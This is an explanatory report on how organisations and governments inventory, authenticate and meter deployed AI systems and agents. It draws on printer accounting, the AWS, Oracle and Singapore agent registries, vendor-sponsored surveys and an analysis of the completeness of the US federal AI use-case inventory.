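# Inventories, authenticated access and usage metering for deployed AI systems

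## What do inventories, logins and usage meters record?

Organisations that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems keep three kinds of records about them. An inventory lists the systems in use, with an owner and a purpose for each. A login record shows which person or program accessed a system, and when. A usage meter counts how much each person or program used. Some governments also require a public register, a list of AI systems that an authority or the public can read. Managers, security staff, auditors and regulators rely on these records to oversee systems they did not build and cannot watch all day.

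Administrators kept the same records about telephone lines, network connections and office machines long before they kept them about AI systems. A shared printer illustrates what each record contributes, because it does nothing until somebody sends it a file.

### The shared office printer

Most offices put an asset number on a shared printer and keep a list that ties the number to a room and a department. The printer itself stores part of this information. *Printer MIB v2* (Bergman, Lewis and McDonald, 2004) standardised the data fields that management software can read from a printer over a network. One field holds a serial number used to look up the printer in a device inventory. Two others name the person who operates the printer and the person who services it, preferably with a phone number or email address.

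Offices use a badge reader to record who printed what, which the inventory does not show. At North Dakota State University (NDSU), a file sent to print waits in a queue on a server. The user walks to any connected printer, taps an ID card, picks the jobs to release and chooses which account to charge. The queue drops any job not released within 24 hours. NDSU's *PaperCut FAQs* give several reasons for the tap, including that it keeps confidential pages from lying in the tray and lets the print office track usage for billing.

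The page counter records how many pages were printed. Augsburg University charges its departments 3.5 cents for each black-and-white impression and 10 cents for each colour one, including toner and paper. A department that printed 2,000 pages in black and white and 300 in colour in a month would owe $70 plus $30, or $100. According to Stanford University's *Cardinal Print Department Billing*, the cost of a copy is charged to the account of the person who made it, wherever the device is, while the lease is a fixed charge that depends on the type of device. A complete bill therefore requires the inventory to identify the type of device, the login to identify the user and the meter to count the pages.

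Maintenance requires less information. A technician uses the lifetime page count, the toner level and the printer's alerts (low toner triggers a warning, and empty toner stops the machine), but doesn't need anyone's name.

The counts are not perfect. One Hewlett-Packard page counter, defined in Observium's *prtmarkerlifecount*, saves its total to permanent memory only once every ten impressions, so a power cut can erase up to nine. At Augsburg's colour price, that is 90 cents. Whether such an error matters depends on how the data are used. *Introduction to Accounting Management* (Aboba, Arkko and Harrington, 2000) lists the main uses as capacity planning, cost allocation, auditing and billing. Someone forecasting next year's demand can work from a sample, but a business that bills by usage loses revenue with each lost record, and an auditor checking the bill needs data at least as reliable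 as the data used to calculate it.

Print records can also help detect misuse, most of it petty. Northern Illinois University expects departments to check their print charges in monthly reports, and can deal with abuse of shared accounts under its ordinary conduct policies. Print records have also been used in an espionage case. In May 2017 a news outlet contacted a US government agency about a Top Secret report it had obtained. *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant* (Garrick, 2017) gives the FBI's account of the search for the source. Creases in the pages suggested that somebody had printed the report and carried it out by hand. The agency found that six people had printed it, but print records could not narrow the search further. The agency then audited the six people's desk computers and found email contact with the outlet on only one, which belonged to a contractor named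 Reality Winner. She later admitted to Garrick that she had printed the report and mailed it. The print records worked well here, but only after the leak and in combination with evidence unrelated to printing.

Such sparse records are largely sufficient for printers because printers do so little. Each job starts with a person who holds a card and ends when the paper comes out, each page costs about the same, and the machine stays in its room. NDSU's system leaves out small printers that plug directly into one person's computer, but these can do little harm. An AI system missing from the inventory ("shadow AI") can do much more, and most of the other limits don't hold for an AI agent, which acts without a person operating it.

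### The same records for an AI system

An inventory requires a definition of what counts as one item. This is trivial for printers, but lawyers and standards bodies have worked for years on the question for AI.

A model is the product of training. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and an architecture that determines how a computer calculates with them. An AI system is a model together with the software, instructions and tools through which people use it. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, after reviewing 896 academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents. Under *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, too, a model is an essential component of an AI system but becomes a system only with additions such as a user interface.

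The distinction between a model and the system built on it matters when something goes wrong. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT because of how OpenAI had collected personal data to train GPT-3.5, the model behind it. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures for users. This changed the system, but as Sun and colleagues point out, the personal data may still have been in the model. An inventory can also fail to separate the two. One model may be used in hundreds of entries, and one product may switch between several models, so an entry that reads "ChatGPT" doesn't identify which model produced a given answer.

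An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools with limited human supervision. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a similar definition in a February 2026 draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a system that receives instructions, fetches further information that the instructions call for, processes the result, perhaps takes an action, and returns a response. The model and the software around it may repeat the fetching step many times in one task. The paper's project does not cover chatbots that answer only from what they learned in training.

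An instance is one running session of an AI system, with its own user and its own history of interaction. The idea comes from *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which roughly compares an instance to a single chat session. Two instances of the same system can behave quite differently because their users gave them different instructions, an attacker hijacked one of them, or one malfunctioned.

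Different authors use "provider" and "deployer" for different parties. Here, a provider is the company that runs a model and sells access to it, and a deployer is the organisation that puts an AI system to use for its staff or customers. Chan and colleagues use "deployer" for the company that runs the system for its users, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and brings it to market or into service under its own name. A hospital that buys access to a model and builds an appointment assistant under the hospital's name is a deployer in the sense used here, and probably also a provider under the EU definitions.

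Logins carry over to AI with less trouble. Authentication means checking that a person or program is who or what it claims to be, and authorisation means deciding what that person or program may do. At the printer, the tap of the card is authentication, and the check that this user may spend from that account is authorisation. A credential is whatever secret or signed object the user presents: a password, a key, or an access token, which is a signed and usually short-lived statement of who may do what. (NIST uses the word more narrowly. In NIST's *Glossary* a password is an "authenticator", and a credential is the record that ties an authenticator to an identity.)

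As NIST defines it, authentication proves only that a claimant possesses and controls an authenticator that belongs to an account. If a colleague borrows an employee's ID card, the log shows the card owner's name. If an agent uses an employee's password, the log likewise shows the employee's name, and a reader cannot tell which of the two acted. When one program hands work to another, tracing an action back to a person takes even more steps.

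Metering means counting use by user, system and time. For language models the usual unit is the token, a fragment of text that is often a short word or part of one. Administrators may also count requests or tool calls, in which a model has other software search, send or change something. A meter gives totals, while a usage log is a time-stamped record of individual requests and actions, with or without their content. Totals are mostly enough for a printer, because pages are so alike, but a token total doesn't show what a model was used for. Summarising a contract and writing malicious software could each use ten thousand tokens and, at the same price per token, produce the same bill.

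### Five things a register can list

People who call for "registering AI" may have different lists in mind. Suppose an airline builds an agent to handle refund requests, using a model it rents from a provider. A register could list the model's developer, the model, the airline's deployed system, what the airline uses it for, or the single running agent that paid one customer one afternoon.

| Entry | In the airline's case | What an overseer learns | What remains unknown |
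|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the model | Whom to ask about training and testing | Which organisations use its models, and for what |
| Model | One version of that model | Test results and known faults that every system built on it may share | The instructions and tools around it |
| Deployed system | The refund agent | Its owner, and whom to call to switch it off | How many instances are running, and what each has done |
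| Use | Deciding refund requests | The purpose and the people affected | Whether actual use keeps to that purpose |
| Running agent | The session that paid the customer | Which instance acted, and for which user | Whether other instances have the same fault |

Entries of the first four kinds last for months or years. A running agent may exist for only a few minutes, and a busy airline would create thousands of them in a day. The easiest lists to maintain are therefore the least useful for examining a particular action. Entries for uses have another weakness, which is that they are usually based on what somebody intended. The EU defines "intended purpose" by what the provider has written in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, and the same article has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for what people may do instead.

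Existing records mostly cannot identify a particular running agent. As Chan and colleagues explain, user accounts separate one user's activity from another's but do not distinguish between two agents working for the same user. An access token for an online service identifies a user or a device to that service only. Documentation describes the system in general. A request may include the system's name as text, but an attacker can copy it. Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance its own identifier, linked to information such as the system's documentation, earlier incidents, or the instance that created it. Aviation already uses a similar method, in which an aircraft's tail number lets people look up the maintenance history of one particular Boeing 747, which they could not do from the model name alone. It is far less clear whether this would work for something as short-lived as an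 agent.

### The five tasks of oversight

Oversight here means knowing what is running, attributing an action, detecting a problem, stopping it, and investigating afterwards. The sections that follow assess each record by how well it supports these five tasks. A record that serves one task well may be useless for another.

An inventory records what is running. Walking round the building is nearly enough to inventory printers, but an inventory of AI systems also includes the tools each system can reach and, where agents are running, the instances active at that moment.

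Attribution means connecting an action to the system that carried it out and to the person or organisation that answers for it. Booth and colleagues want logs to link each action to the agent's identity, and they want the agent linked to a specific user. They also ask how to tie an agent's actions to a human authorisation so that the person cannot later deny having given it. They leave this question open, which suggests that there was no established method in early 2026.

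Detection depends on how quickly usage records arrive as well as on what they contain. A monthly report is soon enough to catch a department overspending on colour printing. Where charges mount quickly, Aboba and colleagues advise sending each usage record at once instead of in batches, because the possible loss grows with the delay. Their examples were fraud on internet telephony and on dial-up access away from home. Usage records for an agent that can send payments need to arrive at least as quickly.

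Stopping an AI system requires knowing who controls it and having a way to cut it off, and Chan and colleagues warn that it may not be clear whom to contact. The airline could withdraw its refund agent's credentials. The provider could refuse requests from the airline's account, but that would also cut off whatever else the airline runs through that account. If a user runs a model on private hardware, no provider can refuse the requests.

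Investigation begins after the harm is done, and it needs detail that the other tasks often don't. If a customer complains about a refund, the airline has to find the instance involved, the instructions it received, and whether a third party had hijacked the session, since that may change who is liable. A monthly total of text tokens doesn't help with any of this, but a usage log that includes content might, if the airline still has it. Financial institutions must keep their records for set periods. Chan and colleagues suggest only that the right period for an AI instance's records may depend on the field of use.

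## How does an organisation find and list its AI systems?

AI systems are hard to find because they may run in a rented data centre, inside an accounting package the company bought years ago, or on a single analyst's laptop. An organisation therefore has to ask people what they run and then search for whatever they left out. After that, somebody has to keep the list accurate, which takes longer than making it.

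### From the first count to retirement

The organisation first has to decide what gets its own entry. For most purposes the deployed system is the best choice, since it has a purpose, an owner and somebody who can switch it off. But this can produce too many entries to review. According to Synapxe's *Singapore Empowers Public Healthcare Professionals with Sector-Wide Agentic AI Platform*, people in Singapore's public healthcare system created over 12,000 agents on one platform, AgentSea, in just over two months. If a reviewer spent 15 minutes on a separate entry for each agent, the first review would take 3,000 hours, or more than a year and a half of one person's work. It would probably make more sense to list AgentSea once, as a platform, and give separate entries only to agents that can open patient records or change something in another system. Every department has to follow the same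 rule so that the organisation can add up their totals.

The organisation next asks each department to declare the AI tools it uses in a short questionnaire, and adds the same questions to its forms for purchases and new projects. Declarations take little effort to collect, and they record what a system is for, which no scan can detect. But people forget some tools, and they may not think of an assistant added to their email program by an update as AI. Some will also keep quiet because they expect a ban. The organisation then searches for undeclared systems using the methods described below.

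Every system needs an owner, a named person with the authority to switch it off. Listing "the IT department" is not enough, because no particular person is then responsible for responding. The Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit body that promotes secure computing, surveyed organisations about the accounts and keys that software uses, and 51% reported no clear ownership. Owners also change jobs, so connecting the inventory to the staff list helps by making a resignation prompt a search for a new owner.

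An organisation classifies its AI systems by risk to decide how much attention each one gets. It helps to ask what the system can change, whether someone can undo the change, whose data it reads, and how much it does before a person checks its work. A tool that summarises minutes and an agent that approves payments belong in different classes, even if they use the same model. The inventory needs a separate field for the legal category, such as "high-risk" under the EU AI Act, because a system that falls outside such categories may still be able to empty a bank account.

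Reviews should happen on a regular schedule and after changes such as a new model version, tool or purpose. To retire a system, the owner first withdraws its credentials, then shuts down the software, then marks the entry as retired. The owner keeps the entry because a complaint may arrive months later, and because deleting it may leave a working credential that nobody remembers.

### What a usable entry contains

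The Cloud Security Alliance, in *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), asks that a registry show who owns an agent, where it runs, what it may access and how it authenticates. An entry that somebody can use in an emergency needs rather more. Suppose a furniture maker with 900 staff runs an agent that reads photographs of receipts, compares them with the travel policy and approves small expense claims. Its entry might look like this:

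| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and name | AI-0147, expense-claims agent |
| Purpose | Check staff claims against the travel policy; approve claims up to £150 |
| Excluded uses | Judging staff performance; investigating fraud |
| Owner and deputy | Head of accounts payable; senior payroll clerk (both by name) |
| Provider and model | Rented model, fixed version, with the provider account that pays for it |
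| Location | Finance project in the company's cloud account |
| Tools and permissions | Read the receipts mailbox and staff list; write approved claims to the ledger; no access to bank details |
| Credential | Service account "expenses-01", expires every 90 days |
| Data and people affected | Names, travel and spending of all 900 staff; some receipts reveal medical visits |
| Risk class and reason | Medium: it commits money, but a clerk can reverse a claim before payday |
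| Human approval | Every claim over £150 |
| Logs | Finance log store, kept for seven years |
| How to stop it | Owner, deputy or duty security officer disables "expenses-01"; two clerks take over the claims |
| Status and review | In use since 2 March 2026; next review 8 March 2027, or on any change of model, tools or purpose |

The entry gives the name of the service account (an account that belongs to a program rather than a person) but never its password or key, because an inventory that held them would be an obvious target for attackers.

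The permissions field is the most dangerous one to get wrong. If a colleague lets the agent change bank details for a week to clear a backlog, and nobody updates the entry, the risk class will also be wrong and a reviewer will be falsely reassured. It is therefore better to copy permissions automatically from the system that enforces them, though a person has to supply the purpose and the excluded uses.

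### Searching for what nobody declared

An organisation can start by searching its invoices and company card statements for the names of AI providers. This finds paid subscriptions, along with a budget holder who can explain them. It misses free accounts, models that are free to download, and AI features that a supplier adds to software under an existing contract. It can also miss services bought through a reseller, which may be listed on the invoice only as "cloud services".

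Many companies use single sign-on, in which one company login opens many applications. The server that handles these logins records which employee opened which application, and often also records when an employee allowed an outside application to read the company mailbox or calendar. These permission records are a good place to look for agents. But an employee who signs up with a private email address appears in neither set of records, and a program that authenticates with its own key bypasses the login page. The records also don't show whether someone chats with an AI product or has built an agent inside it.

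Network logs reveal some of those private accounts because they record connections to a provider's web addresses. Encryption normally hides the content, so the company sees the destination, the time and the amount of data. The logs miss phones on mobile networks and laptops at home unless their traffic passes through the company's systems. They also miss AI inside rented software, because the company's computers contact only the supplier, whose servers then contact the model. A model that runs entirely on a laptop may produce no network traffic.

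Cloud bills and provider keys are better for finding programs. A provider's administration page lists the keys an organisation has issued and how much each one has been used, so a key used for 5,000 requests every night almost certainly belongs to something automated. However, several agents may share a key and look like one system. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* (2026) also warns that organisations experimenting with AI have probably created more service accounts and keys than they intended, so one system may appear several times. Keys that an employee bought privately don't appear on the company's account.

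Scans of staff computers list installed programs and browser extensions, so they are good at finding coding agents and downloaded models. A home-made script is harder to recognise, since the scan may show only that the computer runs Python, a common programming language. The scans can't reach contractors' machines or private devices.

An organisation can search its code repositories for model names, access keys left in the code, and software libraries that call AI models. This can reveal a system before anyone switches it on. But it doesn't show whether the code still runs anywhere, and it misses agents that people assemble from menus without writing code.

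The overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of how many systems both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. Suppose the network logs reveal 40 systems, the code search reveals 30, and 20 appear in both. The logs then show 20 of the 30 systems in the code, or two thirds. If they show two thirds of all systems, the total is 40 divided by two thirds, which is 60. The two searches together found 50, so about 10 remain undiscovered. The calculation assumes that a system missed by one search is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. This is often false, because both searches miss systems such as an agent that someone assembled from menus on a home computer. The true total is then higher than 60.

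### Lists of components

An inventory entry describes a whole system, while a bill of materials lists its parts. For the expense agent, these would include the model and its version, the written instructions, the library that calls the model, the program that reads receipts, and the connectors to the mailbox and the ledger. Software companies already keep such lists for ordinary programs. An AI bill of materials adds models and, if known, their datasets. TechInformed reports that cybersecurity agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand recommend software bills of materials and lists of approved tools for systems built around agents.

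Bills of materials are most useful when a component turns out to be compromised. Biometric Update's *AI agents are already inside your digital infrastructure* describes how the security company SentinelOne blocked a malicious version of LiteLLM, a library for calling AI models, after a coding agent had updated the library with no human involved. A company with bills of materials could search them for LiteLLM and know within minutes which other systems to check. It couldn't rely on them to prevent an infection, because attacks can spread too quickly. In a March 2026 attack on the software library Axios, which the same article describes, the first infection came 89 seconds after the attackers published their version.

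The lists also go out of date. Some agents load extra packages while they run, so a list made on the day of release may omit packages the agent loaded later. For a rented model, the buyer can often record little more than its name and version.

### Three registries: AWS, Oracle and Singapore

Cloud companies now sell registries that fill in part of the inventory automatically. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), made its Agent Registry generally available in August 2026, after a trial version in April. A publisher submits a record describing an agent or tool, a curator approves or rejects it, and colleagues can then search for approved records. Curators also mark records as deprecated when a resource is no longer used.

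Two of the three ways to create a record in AWS's registry depend on someone knowing that the agent exists. That person can type in the record or supply a web address from which the registry fetches the agent's or tool's own technical description. According to AWS's *Comprehensive registry migration guide*, automatic updating works only for descriptions in two standard formats, one for agents and one for the servers that give agents access to tools. Staff have to enter anything in a custom format by hand.

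The third route, new in the August release, is automatic detection. The AWS documentation lists two kinds of resource that it covers, AgentCore Runtimes and AgentCore Gateways, which are AWS's own services for running agents and connecting them to tools. This is narrower than the "complete visibility into their AI landscape" that AWS advertises to customers. Detection finds existing and new Runtimes and Gateways across all of an organisation's member accounts, and links each record to its source. The registry would find the furniture maker's expense agent if it ran on AgentCore, but not if a clerk ran it on a laptop or in another company's cloud.

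Detection also leaves most of the table above blank. It can establish that an agent exists and where it runs, but somebody has to supply its purpose. The example record in the migration guide has fields for name, version, type, technical description and general metadata, but no dedicated field for an accountable owner or a risk class. A customer would have to add these, perhaps in the metadata.

Keeping the records up to date takes work too. InfoQ (2026) reports that in the trial version, any edit sent a record back to draft for fresh approval. This is a sensible precaution when an agent has gained a new tool, but a nuisance for spelling corrections. One tester found that one in three Japanese test searches returned nothing until he added bilingual descriptions. If colleagues can't find an approved agent, they may well build it again.

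Oracle announced an AI Registry that, according to Goldstuck's *Oracle AI World*, covers agents, tools, skills and the servers that connect them to outside systems. It records the ownership, versions, dependencies, permissions and status of each. This record is closer to the expense agent's entry. Testing, policy checks and continuous monitoring belong to a separate governance product, which Oracle was still developing and expected to release within a few months.

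Oracle customers will be able to register agents from other companies' platforms, such as Salesforce, but TK Anand, the Oracle executive in charge, acknowledged to Goldstuck that the level of governance available for these agents would differ. On its own platform, Oracle automatically records which tools an agent calls, what data it reads and who uses it. It presumably has to rely on what the other company reports for an agent hosted elsewhere. A firm with agents on four platforms could therefore have a single list in which some entries are based on direct observation and others on little more than a declaration. The list should show the source of each entry.

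Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) is building a registry of AI agents for the civil service. In June, The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026) reported that the registry would track agents' owners and activities, as part of a set of tools named AI Assistant Desk. Some officers were testing the tools, which GovTech planned to release more widely later in the year. Accompanying controls could stop agents from deleting files or emailing outsiders. On 4 November, a minister told Parliament that an internal registry, apparently the same one, would record the agents each agency deploys and the officers responsible for them. The Straits Times' *S'pore exploring adapting web domain name system to track AI agents* described it as still in development.

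The figure of 150,000 is the number of public officers, not the number of agents the registry will hold. GovTech's *Five Themes Shaping the Next Decade of Tech* refers to a pilot of an agent suite "for 150,000 public employees", which a reader could easily misread as meaning that all of them took part. The healthcare figures suggest that the number of agents could grow quickly once officers can make their own. GovTech is also developing GovHarness, shared infrastructure on which agencies can build and run agents, according to Biometric Update's *Singapore explores internet domain system to identify and track AI agents*. If most agencies built their agents there, GovTech could list them automatically, much as AWS does on AgentCore.

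### How many organisations know what they run?

The most quoted figures come from two Cloud Security Alliance surveys. For the first, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) questioned 285 IT and security professionals online in September and October 2025. In that survey, 21% of organisations maintained a real-time registry or inventory of their agents. A further 32% had records that were not real-time, so just over half had a list of some kind. The usual headline, that only a fifth keep a registry, leaves out this second group. Another 32% planned to build a registry within a year, 8% had none and 9% weren't sure. Among those with registries, 60% used a custom or standalone database and 42% used the system that manages their logins. These shares overlap, so some organisations have at least two lists to reconcile.

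The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) ran the second survey online in January 2026, with 418 respondents. In its press release, the alliance said that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents in their environments" while 68% reported high confidence in their visibility, and presented this as a contradiction. According to the more detailed findings, however, the 82% had discovered previously unknown agents during the past year, so they now knew about those agents. 41% of respondents said this had happened more than once. A company that searches every month and registers the two stray agents it finds would be counted in the 82%, and has decent grounds for confidence. A company that never searches would be left out of the 82% because it finds nothing, though it may feel just as confident.

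At least half of the respondents must have given both answers, since 82% and 68% add up to 150%. Some of them were surely overconfident, but the survey can't show how many because nobody checked their systems.

Respondents to the same survey most often reported finding undeclared agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language-model platforms, including custom assistants and plugins (47%). Forty percent named rented software with built-in automation, and the same share named workflows that developers had created. Agents that employees build inside products the company already pays for need no new invoice and perhaps no new login, so purchase and sign-on records would miss many of them. The administrator of each platform would have to list the agents on it. Only 21% of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents (the match with the other survey's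 21% is a coincidence).

Strata Identity paid for the first survey and Token Security for the second. Both companies sell identity and security products for agents, and both helped write the questions, although the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers. The sponsors benefit if readers conclude that their own organisations have lost track of their agents, so the size of the numbers deserves caution, though sponsorship doesn't make the answers false. In the Token Security survey, 65% of respondents reported an incident involving an agent in the past year. The figure was 47% in the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), published the same month and paid for by another vendor, Zenity. Different respondents or wording could easily explain the 18-point gap, and could move the 82% by as much.

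To get independent evidence, an auditor with no commercial interest in the outcome would have to choose a sample of organisations, search their systems and compare the results with their inventories. Neither survey did this. Outsiders can at least inspect a published inventory, such as the US federal one, but not a company's private one. The surveys are good evidence that undeclared agents are common among the firms that answered, but we can infer little from them about how common they are elsewhere.

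### Does a list change anything by itself?

A sceptic might object that an inventory is just paperwork until agents must be registered to get credentials, because an unregistered agent otherwise runs as well as a registered one.

The objection partly holds for AWS's product. Its approval step controls which agents colleagues can find. The consultancy Xebia explains that the registry handles cataloguing, while a separate gateway carries the live calls to agents and tools. Rejecting a record therefore doesn't by itself stop the agent it describes. An administrator can also set the registry to approve every record automatically, so approval doesn't always mean that someone has reviewed the record.

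The five countries' cybersecurity agencies go further and, according to TechInformed, want operators to maintain a trusted registry and deny access to any agent or key missing from it. At the furniture maker, the ledger would check the expense agent's credential against the inventory and refuse the connection if the entry had lapsed. Marking the agent as retired would then cut it off. The inventory would probably become more accurate too, because an owner whose agent stopped working would quickly find the problem with its entry.

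Such a rule covers only the systems whose access the company controls. An employee can paste a contract into a private chatbot account without using a company credential to log in. An agent that logs in with an employee's password looks like the employee. In the Strata survey, 43% of respondents used or planned to use usernames and passwords for agents, and 44% used or planned to use static keys, which stay valid until somebody changes them. Anyone who copies a registered agent's key can use it for an unregistered one, and the check will let both through. Whether the company can prevent this depends on how it issues credentials to agents.

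The sceptic is right about stopping agents but mostly wrong about finding them, and also underrates plain lists. If a provider announces a serious fault in one model version, a company with an inventory can work out within hours which systems use it and whom to call, even if the inventory controls no credentials.

Strict registration can also increase the number of unregistered systems. If approval takes three weeks, employees will be tempted to use private accounts. A company could reasonably give low-risk tools a credential as soon as someone fills in a short entry, and keep the slow review for agents that can spend money, delete records or contact people outside the company.

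## How complete are government AI registers?

Some governments publish their AI inventories, so outsiders can count the entries, compare one year with the next and look for blanks. The US federal inventory is the best documented. According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 and rated 445 of them "high-impact", a label for AI that is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

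President Trump ordered the inventory in December 2020, and Congress wrote it into law two years later. According to FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*, the original aims were to improve transparency, help agencies coordinate, and inform policy. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules each year and combines the agencies' lists into one file.

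### What agencies have to list

An entry describes a use of AI, so one product can appear many times. Microsoft's Copilot accounts for 102 entries.

The total also includes many uses that aren't running. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a public register rebuilt from OMB's file, counts 1,479 uses in pre-deployment, 440 pilots, 1,040 deployed uses and 314 retired ones. The other 338 have no stage listed. Even if all of those are in operation, fewer than 1,400 of the 3,611 uses are fully deployed. Retired uses appear because agencies must list them for one more year after discontinuing them, which lets outsiders see what an agency has given up.

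Other uses are never listed. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* exempts the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, AI inside national security systems, and most basic and applied research. Agencies may also withhold an entry from the public version where the law allows, but not to avoid embarrassment. AI Analytics counts 24 withheld entries, 15 of them NASA's. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the Justice Department acknowledges its inventory is incomplete for legal reasons. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) says the figures leave out any AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team Trump set up in 2025.

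OMB considered it impractical to require an entry for every use of off-the-shelf software, so it named 20 common AI uses that an agency can report once for all its offices. They include drafting documents, summarising reports, booking travel and unlocking a phone by face recognition. Most are harmless, but the list also includes generating code and managing security controls for information systems. A coding agent with access to live software could plausibly be covered by one of these categories, unless the agency judged it high-impact and gave it its own entry.

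The individual entries also contain less information than the one for the furniture maker's expense agent. OMB asks what problem the AI should solve, what it produces, who supplied it and whether it involves personal data, but has no field for the tools an agent can reach, its permissions or its number of users. In the public version, agencies may remove the entry's identifying number and replace the contact address with a general one, so a reader with a concern may not learn whom to contact.

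Reports differ on how many agencies took part. Government Executive and Smith (2026), in *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*, give 56, while Brookings and AI Analytics give 41. None explains the difference. The most likely reason is that an agency with no AI must still notify OMB, and an agency with only common office tools must certify those, so about 15 agencies probably submitted something without adding an entry to the main list. Smith compares the 56 with 41 agencies in 2024, which makes it look as though 15 joined, but by Brookings' count the number of participating agencies stayed fairly steady.

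### How much did federal AI use grow?

Government Executive reported that the number of listed AI uses had grown 105% from the 2024 list, and Brookings reported 69%. Both calculations are correct, but they start from different versions of that list. The 105% figure starts from the first version, which had 1,757 uses. MeriTalk reported that 37 agencies had contributed to that version, and the government's own *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* describes it as current on 16 December 2024. The list later grew to 2,133 uses from 41 agencies. The 69% figure is better because it starts from this complete list.

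The first version, from December, also underreported the uses that matter most. It contained 227 uses that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety (the label that came before "high-impact"), while the final version contained 351. About a third of the flagged uses in the final version were either missing from the December list or on it without the flag.

NASA's count distorts even the 69% figure. The agency reported 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, more than any other agency except the Department of Health and Human Services. A NASA spokeswoman told the news site FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that the agency's actual use had not changed much. She attributed the jump to new reporting requirements and to feedback on the 2024 list, which led NASA to include research and development uses it had previously left out.

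The Department of Energy had similar trouble with the definition of research. Officials at both agencies told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, that a clarified definition had made their totals fall in 2024. Energy's total then rose by 330% in 2025, to 340. Leaving the two agencies out gives a rough idea of growth elsewhere:

| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
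|---|---|---|---|
| First 2024 list | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| Final 2024 list | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| Final list, without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |
| Final list, without NASA and Energy | about 2,036 | 2,846 | about 40% |

Even the 40% doesn't measure how much more AI the government used. Other agencies may also have become more thorough, which would make the growth look larger than it was. Reporting office tools collectively makes it look smaller. More than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees, an OMB official told a conference, according to FedScoop. Each of those chatbots may add one line to an agency's list, as does a prototype that three researchers are testing. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* comes with estimated licence counts for common tools, which are a better guide to scale than the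 number of entries. Without such counts, the disclosures don't show how much the tools are used, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) provides better evidence of a real change. GAO checked the inventories of 11 agencies for duplicate and missing entries and asked each agency which uses involved generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Between 2023 and 2024, total reported uses rose from 571 to 1,110, while generative uses rose from 32 to 282, or from about 6% to 25% of the total. More thorough reporting could easily double a total, but it is harder to see why it would increase the count for one kind of AI so much more than for the rest. GAO judged the data reliable enough for a general overview, a fairly modest endorsement.

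### The high-impact label and its blank fields

An agency that rates a use as high-impact must test it before deployment, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and, where appropriate, let people appeal against its decisions. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these safeguards in place or stop using the AI. OMB's form has fields for reporting what they have done.

In AI Analytics' rebuild of the OMB file, each of eight safeguard fields is blank for 317 or 318 of the 445 high-impact entries, or about 71%. Only 16 entries list an established appeal process, while 78 list one in progress and 34 mark the question as not applicable.

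Some of the blanks are allowed, because OMB requires the answers only for fully deployed uses, while AI Analytics counts all 445 uses. Brookings looked only at deployed high-impact uses and found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information. This is a fairer measure of compliance, although it counts a use as incomplete even if only one answer is missing. Neither figure proves that agencies skipped the work, since an agency may have tested a system thoroughly but left the answer blank. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs had described its precautions in more detail in 2024. She said the department might still be taking the same care, but she had "a lot less confidence" that it was.

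Whether a use is labelled high-impact depends on the agency's judgement. Agencies flagged about 16% of uses under the old categories in 2024 and 12% as high-impact in 2025. Rates vary widely between agencies, with 59% at Veterans Affairs, 36% at Justice, and 2 of 447 uses at Health and Human Services. NASA flagged one of its 425 uses, but a low rate is plausible there because most of its AI is still in research.

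FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are ‘high impact.’* traced the four uses that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had flagged in 2024 and found none of them marked high-impact a year later. One was a Palantir system that extracts information about the parents of children separated from their families at the border. The department now says the system only extracts key data points and isn't "a principal basis" for any decision. A planned tool that would read and initially score applicants' essays for health-service scholarships also lacks the label, although a low score could affect an applicant's chances.

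Across the government, agencies classified 110 AI uses as not high-impact even though OMB's rules presume that they are. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years and found that 175 flagged uses kept an equivalent label, 32 lost theirs and 8 other uses gained one. The 32 included FBI tools for sorting threats. More than half of the downgrades relied on the "principal basis" wording. Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings researcher who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop she found this definition extremely narrow.

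Friedler would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. This question would be easier to answer, because an official can nearly always point to a person who made the final decision. It would also extend the safeguards to many more uses, including some that hardly need them.

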